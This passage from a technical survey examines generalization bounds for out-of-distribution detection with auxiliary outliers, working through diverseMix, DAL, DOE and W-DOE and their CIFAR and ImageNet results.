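The theorems require auxiliary outliers to lie inside the outlier region, away from ID data. Large image collections rarely meet this requirement exactly, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some classes in their auxiliary data overlap with CIFAR classes. The effect depends on how much of the auxiliary set overlaps. Trucks, for example, make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Suppose a training mixture is half ID data and half auxiliary outliers, and the trucks in both halves look alike. If trucks make up less than a tenth of the auxiliary set, the lowest-error detector still accepts them as ID, though with less confidence. If they make up more than a tenth, it flags every truck as an outlier, and the false-alarm rate rises by ten percentage points.

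Overlap also undermines the claim that every ideal detector for the test data is ideal for the training data. In the running example of bell curves, with means 0 (ID data), 4 (auxiliary outliers) and 2.5 (test outliers) and equal shares of ID data and outliers, the best threshold is 2 for the training mixture and 1.25 for the test mixture. Using 1.25 on the training mixture raises the error from 2.3% to 5.4%. Each bell curve also extends over the whole line, so the auxiliary outliers already cover every region. Diversity by inclusion therefore can't be increased, although the test miss rate is far from zero.

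### A class that is rich and simple at once

Even without overlap, the inclusion can fail if the class is too limited. Suppose ID data lie between 0 and 1, the class contains only one-sided thresholds in either direction, and the auxiliary outliers lie between 2 and 3. The best detectors flag large values and make no training errors. Now suppose we add outliers between −2 and −1 until they make up 80% of the auxiliary set. No threshold can catch both groups without also flagging ID data, so the best detectors now flag small values and miss all the original outliers. If 80% of the test outliers lie on the right and 20% on the left, the added diversity raises the miss rate from 20% to 80%.

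Yao and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the class is a universal approximator, meaning it can represent any detector closely enough. Taken literally, this assumption lets the class label the $M$ training points in every possible way, which gives it a Rademacher complexity of 1 when "accept" and "flag" are coded as $+1$ and $-1$. The complexity term alone then pushes the bound on test error above 100%, so the bound is vacuous under the same assumption that the ordering of ideal detectors relies on.

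One way around this problem is to require only that the class contain a detector that is correct on all ID data and all outliers. Such a class can still be small. For example, the detectors that accept a single interval form a class with VC dimension 2. ID data again lie between 0 and 1 and auxiliary outliers between 2 and 3, while half of the test outliers lie between 2 and 3 and half between −2 and −1. The detector that accepts the interval from 0 to 1 classifies all of these correctly. With 20,000 training examples, a standard VC estimate puts $R_M(H)$ at about 4.5 percentage points, and the confidence term adds 0.9 points at $\delta=5\%$.

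But the interval from −3 to 1.5 also fits the training data perfectly, and it accepts every outlier on the left. With equal shares of ID data and outliers, the shift term is therefore 25%, the same as for a universal approximator. The total bound on test error is about 30%, which allows a miss rate of up to 61%. So the complexity problem can be solved, at least for simple classes, but solving it doesn't reduce the shift term from uncovered outliers. That term stays at its maximum if even one detector in the class fits the training data and accepts those outliers.

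### What training can remove

As the name suggests, training drives the reducible error to zero if it finds a detector that is exactly ideal on $S$. A detector that is only close to ideal can have a large reducible error, because the term weights each disagreement by the difference between training and test frequencies.

Suppose a detector makes no false alarms and misses only one kind of outlier, which makes up 1% of the auxiliary set and 60% of the test outliers. If ID data makes up half of both the training and test mixtures, the training error is 0.5%. The reducible error is half the difference between 60% and 1%, or 29.5%. The shift term is zero because the auxiliary set covers every kind of outlier, so the three terms add up to 30%, which is the detector's true test error. A developer who looked only at the training error and the list of auxiliary classes could not foresee this high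 test error.

So a low training error ensures a low test error only if auxiliary outliers are common enough, relative to test outliers, in the regions where test outliers occur. Theorem 2 does not account for frequency, because it defines diversity only by which regions are covered. If a developer adds new groups while keeping the auxiliary set the same size, each old group becomes rarer, and a network's few training errors may now fall on the group that the test outliers come from.

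### Mixing outliers to create new ones

Collecting a diverse auxiliary set is expensive, and several methods try to manufacture diversity instead. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, object that earlier methods assume the collected outliers are already numerous and representative enough. They extrapolate from the given outliers. Yao and colleagues interpolate between them. Their method, diverseMix, builds on mixup, which blends two training inputs:

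$$\hat x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

For images this is a weighted average of pixel values. The theory assumes that a blend of outliers from two semantic groups belongs to neither group. The blends then add something the original set lacked, so the enlarged set is more diverse. By Theorem 3, training on the enlarged set does not raise the bound.

The assumption on mixing does not guarantee that blends of outliers are themselves outliers. Suppose one group of outliers sits at −4, another at 4, and the ID data are centred on 0. An equal blend of the two groups is 0, the most typical ID value. This example satisfies the assumption, since 0 belongs to neither outlier group, but it violates the definition of diversity, which requires the enlarged set to stay inside the outlier region. Theorem 3 therefore needs the further premise that blends never fall among the ID data.

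The violation can be common. If $\lambda$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the blends of −4 and 4 are spread evenly between those points, and 49% fall between −1.96 and 1.96, where 95% of ID data lie. If the groups instead follow $N(-4,1)$ and $N(4,1)$ and $\lambda$ is always one half, the blends are normally distributed around 0 with a smaller spread than the ID data, and 99.4% fall in that range.

Training on such blends distorts the score. Suppose half of the training data are ID, a quarter are original outliers and a quarter are equal blends. An input at 0 then has a 59% probability of being ID, compared with almost 100% without the blends. At 1.96, near the edge of the ID data, the probability is 76%. A detector that learned these probabilities would rate the most typical inputs as less likely to be ID than inputs near the edge.

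In high-dimensional data, the midpoint of two outliers is less likely to be accepted as an inlier. In the arrangement that Mirzaei and colleagues study, the best detector accepts everything within $\alpha/2$ of the centre, where $\alpha$ is the outliers' distance from the centre. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of two random outliers lies about $0.71\alpha$ from the centre, outside the accepted sphere. Photographs probably behave more like this than like points on a line, since an equal blend of a scene and a texture looks like a double exposure, not a clean picture of a truck.

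But the same observation weakens the theorem as an explanation. For a rich class, new auxiliary outliers lower the shift term only if they cover places where test outliers occur. If blends add only images that look like double exposures, they do not cover test outliers such as ordinary photographs of house numbers, and the shift term does not change. Any benefit would then have to come from how the network generalises from blends to ordinary photographs.

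The choice of images to mix also matters. MixOE, an earlier method, blends outliers with ID images, which was meant to add diversity. In tests by Wan and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it did much worse than plain outlier exposure. On near outliers, which resemble the ID images, its FPR95 was 51.45%, compared with 19.84% for plain outlier exposure and 48.17% for the softmax score without any outliers. On far outliers, the three figures were 33.84%, 13.13% and 31.72%.

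### The experiments

Yao and colleagues report that diverseMix has an FPR95 of 1.92% on CIFAR-10, against 2.54% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 8.51% and 15.14%, or about 85 missed outliers per thousand instead of 151. These results support the method more directly than the theorem, because the improvement could have come from blends that covered more test outliers or from blends that simply made the network's outputs smoother.

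A more targeted experiment varied the number of outliers and the number of outlier classes separately. Larger auxiliary sets usually have more of both, so comparing them with smaller sets cannot separate the two effects. Under the bound, more images from the same classes shrink the complexity term, while new classes can also reduce the uncovered mass. Yao and colleagues conclude that limited diversity keeps existing methods from generalising to unknown outliers. When Wan and colleagues discarded varying shares of the auxiliary outliers on CIFAR-100, they found that using more outliers did not always give the best detector, which is compatible with this conclusion.

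Even a large number of auxiliary classes does not guarantee coverage. For ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet, the benchmark uses the other 800 ImageNet classes as the auxiliary set. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, plain outlier exposure lowered FPR95 on near outliers from 70.35% for the softmax baseline to 59.12%. It made no useful difference on far outliers, where FPR95 was 54.95%, compared with 54.51% for the baseline. In newer runs by Wan and colleagues, error was much lower overall, and outlier exposure helped less on near outliers, lowering FPR95 from 54.82% to 52.55%. On far outliers, FPR95 again barely changed, from 35.43% to 35.18%.

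Their results on CIFAR-100 suggest that semantic classes may be the wrong thing to count. The auxiliary outliers came from 597 classes in the style of Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small ImageNet pictures, and shared no classes with the ID data or the test outliers. The table gives FPR95 on each test set for plain outlier exposure and for AOE, the method Wan and colleagues propose.

| Test outliers | Plain outlier exposure | AOE |
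|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.26% | 59.91% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 53.31% | 51.00% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.84% | 24.72% |
| Textures | 55.83% | 52.02% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 58.30% | 56.74% |

Plain outlier exposure detected practically all the unseen classes from Tiny ImageNet but missed more than half of the outliers from every other source. The benchmark groups Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as near outliers and reports their average miss rate, 30.73%, which hides the difference between them. The network seems to have learned to recognise the look of the auxiliary dataset. Training on hundreds of semantic groups from one source apparently covered little beyond other groups from that source.

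AOE's target for each auxiliary outlier is the model's own prediction, flattened by a learned factor called the temperature. Wan and colleagues motivate this target with an upper bound on the margin, the difference between the average scores of ID data and outliers. A method with a higher upper bound need not have a larger margin, which is also the weakness of Theorem 2. Leaving aside a remainder term, their formula is largest when the outputs on outliers are perfectly even, which is the target in ordinary outlier exposure. They also give a generalization bound, but it concerns the distance between the flattened targets and an assumed true relation between outliers and classes, and does not limit misses on unseen outliers.

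The drop on house numbers, from 52% to 25%, is still large, even though AOE's result had a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. Both columns use the same auxiliary outliers, so their uncovered mass is the same. The improvement must come from how the trained network treats inputs unlike any it saw in training. The diversity bound does not account for this, because its shift term is always set by the worst detector that fits the training data.

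## Transport-distance bounds and training on worst-case outliers

Under the diversity bound, a test outlier just outside the auxiliary region counts the same as one far away, because a rich class contains detectors that accept either of them. But if a network's output changes only slowly with its input, and it is unconfident on an auxiliary outlier, it has to be fairly unconfident on similar inputs too. Wang and colleagues use this to derive a bound in which the gap depends on how far the test outliers are from the auxiliary ones. They also propose a training method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), to shrink that gap.

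### The transport distance

Suppose half of the auxiliary outliers sit at 2 and half at 4, while half of the test outliers sit at 1 and half at 5. One way to turn the first distribution into the second is to move the outliers at 2 to 1 and those at 4 to 5, which costs an average of 1 unit of movement. Sending 2 to 5 and 4 to 1 costs an average of 3. The transport distance is the lowest average cost, here 1. In general,

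$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,c(x,x'),$$

where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$, and each $\pi$ is a plan for moving all of $P$ onto $Q$. When the cost is a metric, this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. DAL uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. For two bell curves of equal width on a line, the distance is the difference between their means, so it is 1.5 for the auxiliary outliers $N(4,1)$ and test outliers $N(2.5,1)$ of the running example.

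f-divergences, such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation, compare how much probability two distributions give to each point and ignore how far apart the points are. Suppose the auxiliary outliers are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and the test outliers evenly between 3.1 and 4.1. The KL divergence of the test outliers from the auxiliary outliers is infinite, and the total variation is 1, its maximum. If the test outliers lie between 100 and 101 instead, both values stay the same, but the transport distance rises from 1.1 to 98.

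### From distance to detection risk

Let $\ell_w(x)$ be the outlier loss of a network with weights $w$, measured from its minimum, so that an even spread over the classes has a loss of zero. $R_I(w)$ is the average classification loss on ID data, and $R_A(w)$ and $R_O(w)$ are the average outlier losses on auxiliary and test outliers. The bound assumes that the outlier loss is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant $L$ and all inputs

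$$|\ell_w(x)-\ell_w(x')|\le L\,c(x,x').$$

Take any plan $\pi$ that moves $P_A$ onto $P_O$. Then

$$R_O(w)-R_A(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell_w(x')-\ell_w(x)\big]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,c(x,x').$$

This is true of every plan, so the right-hand side can use the cheapest one, which costs $W_c(P_O,P_A)$. The network that training finds, $\hat w$, also comes close to the lowest risk attainable on the training distributions, up to sampling error. With $\alpha$ as the weight of the outlier loss, this gives

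$$R_I(\hat w)+\alpha R_O(\hat w)\le \min_w\big[R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w)\big]+\alpha L\,W_c(P_O,P_A)+O\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+O\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big).$$

The sampling terms depend implicitly on the size of the network. In a corollary by Wang and colleagues, the ID term grows with $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. For two million parameters and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that factor is 6.3 before the other constants.

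### The size of the Lipschitz constant

Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because the loss is Lipschitz whenever the activation functions are Lipschitz and the inputs and weights are bounded. That makes $L$ finite, but it could still be very large, and they give no numerical value. A simple upper estimate of $L$ is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. If each of 40 layers can stretch it by a factor of 1.5, the estimate is about 11 million.

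It is easier to ask how small $L$ would have to be. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the cheapest plan changes each value by 0.25 on average. The transport distance is then 768. In the earlier example with ten classes, an average loss of 0.02 above the minimum limited the miss rate on auxiliary outliers to $0.02/0.368$. For test outliers, the limit becomes

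$$\frac{0.02+768\,L}{0.368}.$$

This limit falls below 95% only if $L$ is less than about 0.00043. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, a common adversarial perturbation that is hard to see, could then raise the loss by at most 0.041. Outlier-exposed detectors are usually far more sensitive to small input changes than that. If such a change could take just one image from evenly spread class probabilities to a confidence of 0.5, $L$ would be at least 0.0038, and the limit on the miss rate would be about 800%. The limit is this high because the distance between auxiliary and test images is about eight times the size of the perturbation. The number of pixels doesn't affect it, since it scales both distances equally.

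### Training on the worst distribution in a ball

Training can't easily make $L$ that small, but it can try to reduce the distance that $L$ multiplies. DAL replaces the auxiliary distribution with a ball of radius $\rho$, which contains every distribution within transport distance $\rho$ of $P_A$. It then trains the network on whichever distribution in the ball gives the highest outlier loss:

$$\min_w\Big[R_I(w)+\alpha\,R_O(w;\rho)\Big],\qquad R_O(w;\rho)=\sup_{W_c(P',P_A)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P'}\,\ell_w(x).$$

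A KL ball contains only distributions that put all their mass where auxiliary outliers already occur, so it would not serve this purpose. Wang and colleagues say the same of every f-divergence, which is slightly too strong, because a total-variation ball lets a small share of the outliers move anywhere, however far.

Searching over all distributions in the ball is infeasible, so DAL uses an equivalent, or dual, problem. Put a price $\gamma\ge0$ on each unit of movement. For any $P'$ in the ball, let $\pi$ be the cheapest plan from $P_A$ to $P'$. Then

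$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}\,\ell_w(x')=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell_w(x')-\gamma c(x',x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi c(x',x)\le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_A}\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_w(x')-\gamma c(x',x)\big]+\gamma\rho .$$

A known theorem turns this into an equality at the best price:

$$R_O(w;\rho)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_A}\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_w(x')-\gamma c(x',x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The search over distributions has become a separate search around each auxiliary outlier for the nearby point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for distance from that outlier.

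The running example shows how pessimistic the worst case can be. The detector flags $x>1.645$, and the loss is 1 for an accepted outlier and 0 for a flagged one. (This loss jumps at the threshold, so it isn't Lipschitz, but the dual still works.) An opponent may move the auxiliary outliers $N(4,1)$ by 1.5 on average. To cause the most misses, the opponent moves the flagged outliers closest to the threshold just across it, until the average move reaches 1.5. The miss rate is then 77%. The dual gives the same answer at $\gamma$ of about 0.325, where $\gamma\rho$ is 0.49 and the average of the supremum is 0.28. The test outliers $N(2.5,1)$ lie exactly on the edge of this ball, and their true miss rate is 19.6%. The discrepancy bound for the same detector was 56%.

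### What the ball removes from the bound

Theorem 3 of the DAL paper bounds the risk on test outliers after training on the worst case:

$$R_I(\hat w)+\alpha R_O(\hat w)\le\min_w\big[R_I(w)+\alpha R_O(w;\rho)\big]+\alpha L\max\{W_c(P_O,P_A)-\rho,\,0\}+\text{sampling terms}.$$

If $\rho$ is at least the distance to the test outliers, $P_O$ is in the ball, so the loss on it can't exceed the worst-case loss and the gap vanishes. If $\rho$ is smaller, consider the mixture

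$$P'=\frac{\rho}{W_c(P_O,P_A)}\,P_O+\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{W_c(P_O,P_A)}\Big)P_A .$$

This distribution is at distance $\rho$ from $P_A$, so it belongs to the ball. Its distance from $P_O$ is $W_c(P_O,P_A)-\rho$, and the Lipschitz argument is then needed only for this remaining distance.

A larger ball also raises the first term, because it contains worse distributions. Up to the distance of the test outliers, enlarging the ball can't make the bound worse. The worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary auxiliary loss by at most $L\rho$, which is also the amount that the gap shrinks (leaving aside the sampling terms). The bound improves if the network's worst-case loss rises by less than this. Beyond that distance, the gap can't shrink any further, and the first term can only go up. A developer doesn't know this distance, because it depends on the test outliers.

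### When the ball reaches the ID data

No network, however flexible, can make both losses small once $\rho$ reaches $d=W_c(P_I,P_A)$, the distance from the auxiliary outliers to the ID data. The ball then contains $P_I$ itself, so the network is trained to be both confident and unconfident on the same images. With ten classes and $\alpha=1$, the sum of the two losses on those images is at least 1.05, a minimum reached when the confidence in the correct class is 0.55. A bound of that size would still hold if the network classified ID data perfectly but had a confidence of 0.78 on every test outlier.

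The worst-case miss rate over the ball is at least $1-\mathrm{FA}(h)$, the share of ID data that the detector accepts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the guarantee can be no better than a 95% miss rate, which is the rate achieved by flagging 5% of inputs at random.

The guarantee also deteriorates well before that point. The mixture used in the proof of Theorem 3 works with ID data in place of test outliers: a ball of radius $\rho<d$ contains a distribution in which a share $\rho/d$ of the outliers look exactly like ID data. Therefore

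$$\sup_{W_c(P',P_A)\le\rho}P'(h\text{ accepts})\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{d}\Big)M_A(h)+\frac{\rho}{d}\,\big(1-\mathrm{FA}(h)\big).$$

If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses no auxiliary outliers, its worst-case miss rate is at least 47.5% at a transport radius of half the distance from the auxiliary outliers to the ID data. The rate is much higher for the running detector, because the worst-case shift only has to move outliers to the threshold, not to the centre of the ID data. Its worst-case miss rate reaches 95% at a radius of 2.14, although the ID data are at a distance of 4.

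To remove the gap, the ball must have a radius of at least $W_c(P_O,P_A)$, so it is useful only when the test outliers are nearer to the auxiliary outliers than the ID data are, and preferably much nearer. This excludes some outliers that are very easy to detect. For example, test outliers from $N(8,1)$ lie far from the ID data, and the running detector catches practically all of them. But they are 4 units from the auxiliary outliers, just like the ID data, so a ball large enough to include them also includes the ID data and guarantees nothing. This happens because the ball grows equally in all directions, so it cannot extend away from the ID data without also extending toward it.

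Real images may often fail the condition in pixel space. CIFAR-10's photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that DAL uses for auxiliary outliers, so CIFAR-10 is probably closer to that collection, pixel by pixel, than the SVHN house numbers are.

### How the algorithm differs from the theorem

DAL perturbs an image's embedding, the features that the network computes just before its final classification layer, rather than its pixels. For each auxiliary outlier in a training batch, it starts from a tiny random perturbation and takes ten gradient steps to increase the outlier loss minus $\gamma$ times the perturbation's size. If the average perturbation size in the batch exceeds $\rho$, DAL increases $\gamma$; otherwise it decreases $\gamma$. The network then trains on the perturbed features and on ordinary ID images.

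If the part of the network that computes the features stayed fixed, the theorem could apply with features in place of pixels. The Lipschitz constant $L$ would then concern only the final layer, and it would be at most the largest difference between the weights that connect any single feature to two classes, which developers could calculate. But DAL normally trains the whole network, so the features change, and a radius of 10 may mean something quite different at the end of training than at the start. The distance to the test outliers changes as well.

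Wang and colleagues also tested DAL on CIFAR-100 with every layer but the last fixed. It lowered FPR95 from 50.09% for outlier exposure to 43.37%. When they trained the whole network, DAL lowered FPR95 from 43.14% to 29.68%. This reduction is about twice as large as the one with fixed layers, even though the theorem is harder to apply when the whole network is trained.

Wang and colleagues also chose the radius empirically rather than from the theorem, which would require a radius close to the unknown distance of the test outliers. They selected it from five values between 0.01 and 100, using validation data held out from the ID data and auxiliary outliers. They acknowledge that the resulting ball may not include the real test outliers and that the bound may not be very tight.

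### Results of DAL

With 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers, DAL lowered average FPR95 over five test sets from 4.67% to 2.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.14% to 29.68% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 results vary a lot between test sets:

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.73% | 19.35% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 16.30% | 16.05% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 47.97% | 26.05% |
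| Textures | 50.39% | 37.60% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 54.30% | 49.35% |
| Average | 43.14% | 29.68% |

The average gain on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the variation between runs. Over five runs, outlier exposure averaged 41.47% (standard deviation 0.61 points) and DAL averaged 30.17% (standard deviation 0.29 points).

But some of the gain comes from longer training, since DAL ran for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and outlier exposure for only ten. With 50 epochs, outlier exposure reached an FPR95 of 3.07% on CIFAR-10 and 37.35% on CIFAR-100, which closes about four fifths of the original gap on CIFAR-10 and two fifths on CIFAR-100. The choice of score also matters, and the figures so far use the largest class probability. With ASH, a score that first simplifies the network's internal activations, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 33.82% on CIFAR-100 and DAL had 29.73%.

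The effect was small on ImageNet. FPR95 fell from 57.34% to 55.49% on textures and rose from 73.87% to 74.23% on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

The experiments on the radius support the argument about ID data. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings at their defaults, the results were:

| Radius $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 2.91% | 2.98% | 2.56% | 2.58% | 95.48% |

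At a radius of 100, the detector is no better than random flagging. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 at that radius is mostly between about 85% and 98%. A very low cap on the penalty $\gamma$ often has the same effect, since large perturbations are then only lightly penalized. Wang and colleagues explain that worst-case features can then occupy regions that should belong to ID data.

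The left side of the table is harder to reconcile with the theorem. A thousandfold increase in the radius, from 0.01 to 10, changed FPR95 by only about a third of a percentage point. If DAL worked by bringing test outliers into the ball, the radius should matter more. One possible reason is that the algorithm caps $\gamma$, so perturbations can exceed the chosen radius when the cap binds. Another is that perturbing features helps mainly by making the final layer smoother, and a small perturbation may be enough for that.

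### DOE and W-DOE

Earlier in 2023, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, had already trained on worst-case outliers, but without a transport ball. Their method, Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure (DOE), perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. For a layer with weight matrix $V$, input $z$ and perturbation matrix $B$,

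$$\big[V(I+\eta B)\big]z=V\big[(I+\eta B)z\big],$$

so changing the weights has the same effect as transforming the layer's input. By looking for a harmful change to the weights, DOE implicitly looks for a harmful transformation of the auxiliary outliers.

DOE measures harm by regret, which is the outlier loss on a distribution minus the lowest outlier loss that any network in the class could reach on it. The subtraction accounts for distributions that may be too hard for any network to fit. With the usual outlier loss, however, it doesn't change which distribution is worst, because a network with all final-layer weights set to zero spreads its probability evenly on every input and so reaches the minimum loss on every distribution. Regret therefore can't resolve the conflict on ID data, since the subtracted term depends only on outlier loss and ignores classification. In practice, DOE estimates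 regret from a gradient, so its search may still choose different perturbations than a search for the highest loss would.

An ablation on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary outliers, compared DOE with other kinds of robust training. FPR95 was 45.68% for outlier exposure, 46.93% for training on the worst distribution in a ball defined by chi-squared divergence (another f-divergence), 42.85% for a Wasserstein ball and 25.38% for DOE. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of both ball methods to their focus on test outliers within the auxiliary region. That explanation fits the chi-squared ball but not the Wasserstein ball, which extends beyond the region. Perturbing the weights with random Gaussian noise, without searching for a worst case, lowered FPR95 to 32.78%.

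DOE's theory shows that perturbing the weights can change the distribution of the outliers, but it does not limit where they end up. Its convergence result concerns only DOE's own training objective. *W-DOE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a transport ball to obtain a bound for unseen outliers. Its algorithm still perturbs the weights, but also penalises perturbations that move the features too far. The bound has the same gap as DAL's, $\alpha L\max\{W_c(P_O,P_A)-\rho,0\}$. Unlike DAL's, it covers worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss, which adds a term for the lowest outlier loss attainable on the test outliers. Wang and colleagues call this term typically negligible. For the usual outlier loss, measured from its minimum, the term is exactly zero by the same argument about final-layer weights, so regret equals loss. The theorem then gives essentially the same guarantee as DAL's,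 with a different complexity term, and still depends on the unknown $L$.

A simulation in the W-DOE paper illustrates when worst-case training should help. ID data have mean −2.5, auxiliary outliers 3.5 and test outliers 0.5, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ordinary boundary lies halfway between ID data and auxiliary outliers, at 0.5, and misses half of the test outliers. Wang and colleagues reason that worst-case training moves the boundary towards the ID data by $\rho$. A radius of 0.9 would put it at −0.4, where it misses about 4% of the test outliers and still causes almost no false alarms. This works because the test outliers lie between the other two groups and the boundary has plenty of empty space to move into. However, the reasoning assumes that all auxiliary outliers shift together. The ball of radius 0.9 also contains a distribution in which 15% of them coincide with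 the ID data, and no boundary can separate those from ID data.

Wang and colleagues also explain that too large a radius hurts because a network has limited capacity to fit all the distributions in the ball. Another reason is the conflict on ID data, which more capacity would not remove.

Over five runs on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 35.17% for outlier exposure, 26.48% for DOE and 23.55% for W-DOE. All three methods used the same score, the largest raw output before conversion to probabilities. This score lowers outlier exposure's FPR95 by about ten points compared with the original DOE comparison. Wang and colleagues also credit the transport constraint with more stable training, but the standard deviation between runs barely changed, from 0.98 points for DOE to 0.94 for W-DOE.

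## Why bounds without a coverage assumption become vacuous

Each bound so far depends on the unknown test outliers through a discrepancy, an uncovered mass or a transport distance. When that quantity is large enough to make the bound vacuous, the bound may simply be loose. The detector may still do well on the test outliers, and a better analysis could show this. But it is also possible that no better bound exists, because the detector could miss every test outlier without contradicting anything the developer knows. In that case, a useful bound requires a further assumption about the test outliers.

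### From discrepancy to total variation

The discrepancy is a maximum over the detectors in the class, so adding detectors can only raise it. Its upper limit is the total variation, which takes the maximum over all regions $B$. If $p_A$ and $p_O$ are the densities of the two outlier distributions, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_O)=\sup_{B}\big|P_O(B)-P_A(B)\big|=\tfrac12\int\big|p_O(x)-p_A(x)\big|\,dx .$$

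The difference in probability between test and auxiliary outliers is largest on the region where test outliers are denser, so any class that can approximate this region has a discrepancy close to the total variation. The total variation is 1 when the two distributions have disjoint supports, even if the supports nearly touch.

In the running example, with auxiliary outliers from $N(4,1)$ and test outliers from $N(2.5,1)$, the discrepancy for one-sided thresholds already equals the total variation of 0.547, so a richer class can't increase it. For test outliers from $N(-4,1)$, the discrepancy is 0 for two-sided detectors but 0.9999 for the class of all detectors, because that class includes the detector that accepts every negative number. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states the domain-adaptation bound with total variation in place of the divergence, so even a well-chosen class can't make the shift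 term smaller.

### How well networks tell image collections apart

The discrepancy of a class of neural networks could in principle stay well below the total variation. Experiments in which networks name the source of an image put a lower limit on it. Suppose a network sorts new images, half of them auxiliary outliers and half test outliers, with accuracy $a$. If $B$ is the region that it labels "test outlier", then

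$$a=\tfrac12P_O(B)+\tfrac12\big(1-P_A(B)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_O(B)-P_A(B)=2a-1 .$$

A detector that accepts exactly the images in $B$ therefore forces the discrepancy of its class up to at least $2a-1$.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to name the collection each photograph came from. One test used ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer set whose makers tried to follow ImageNet's collection procedure exactly. Most tests used three large collections at a time, so guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. These collections included YFCC, CC, DataComp and LAION, which contain images from the web. For three collections and accuracy $a$, the same calculation shows that the discrepancy, averaged over the pairs, is at least $1.5a-0.5$.

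| Who or what named the collection | Collections | Accuracy | Discrepancy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | 81.8% | 0.64 |
| Standard network | YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7% | 0.89 |
| Standard network | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% | 0.77 |
| Standard network | CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8% | 0.44 |
| Network with 7,000 parameters | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 72.4% | 0.59 |
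| Linear classifier on fixed features | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 76.2% | 0.64 |
| People | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 45.4% | 0.18 |

The third combination in the table is typical, since 16 of the 20 that Liu and He tried gave an accuracy above 80%. With a discrepancy of 0.89, an auxiliary miss rate of 2% and a complexity term of 3%, the bound on test misses is 94%, about the miss rate of random flagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. The datasets in these combinations are all broad collections that people find hard to tell apart. Auxiliary outliers from the web and test outliers such as house numbers differ far more visibly, so their discrepancy is probably closer to 1. A smaller network would not make the bound useful either, since 7,000 parameters are enough for a discrepancy of 0.59.

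These figures come from new images, as they must, because networks can memorise training images. When Liu and He randomly split a single collection into three parts, networks could memorise which part each training image belonged to with 100% accuracy for 10,000 images per part, but accuracy on new images was about 33%. A developer who measured the discrepancy on training images would have found the maximum possible value, even though all three parts came from the same distribution.

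Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to traces of resizing. The images in the collections have different original sizes, and scaling them to the network's input size leaves patterns that depend on the original size. Given 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, their networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp, the collection where that size is most common. Networks trained only on the distortions from resizing reached 88–89% accuracy, compared with 84–87% on the images themselves. Liu and He had tried to rule out such low-level cues by blurring images and adding noise, but Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that this does not remove the resizing traces.

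They then grouped the images by features from DINOv2, a network whose features mostly reflect an image's content, without using the collections' names. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. Grouping does not search for the detector that best separates the collections, so this low match does not imply a small discrepancy for detectors based on content. A linear classifier on the same features reached 67% accuracy, which corresponds to an average discrepancy of at least 0.50.

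Resizing traces make the bound loose only if the trained detector doesn't use them. Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 detector caught few outliers from outside its auxiliary dataset, which suggests that real detectors can rely on such cues. For those detectors, a large discrepancy correctly indicates that they may miss test outliers.

### When a maximal discrepancy is harmless

The discrepancy between auxiliary and test outliers can be 1 even when they differ only in the colour of one pixel. Yet a detector that ignores this pixel misses the same share of each group.

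More generally, let $F$ be the set of features that a detector $h$ uses, and let $P_A^F$ and $P_O^F$ be the distributions of those features alone. Whether $h$ accepts an input depends only on $F$, so

$$M_O(h)\;\le\;M_A(h)+\mathrm{TV}\big(P_A^F,P_O^F\big).$$

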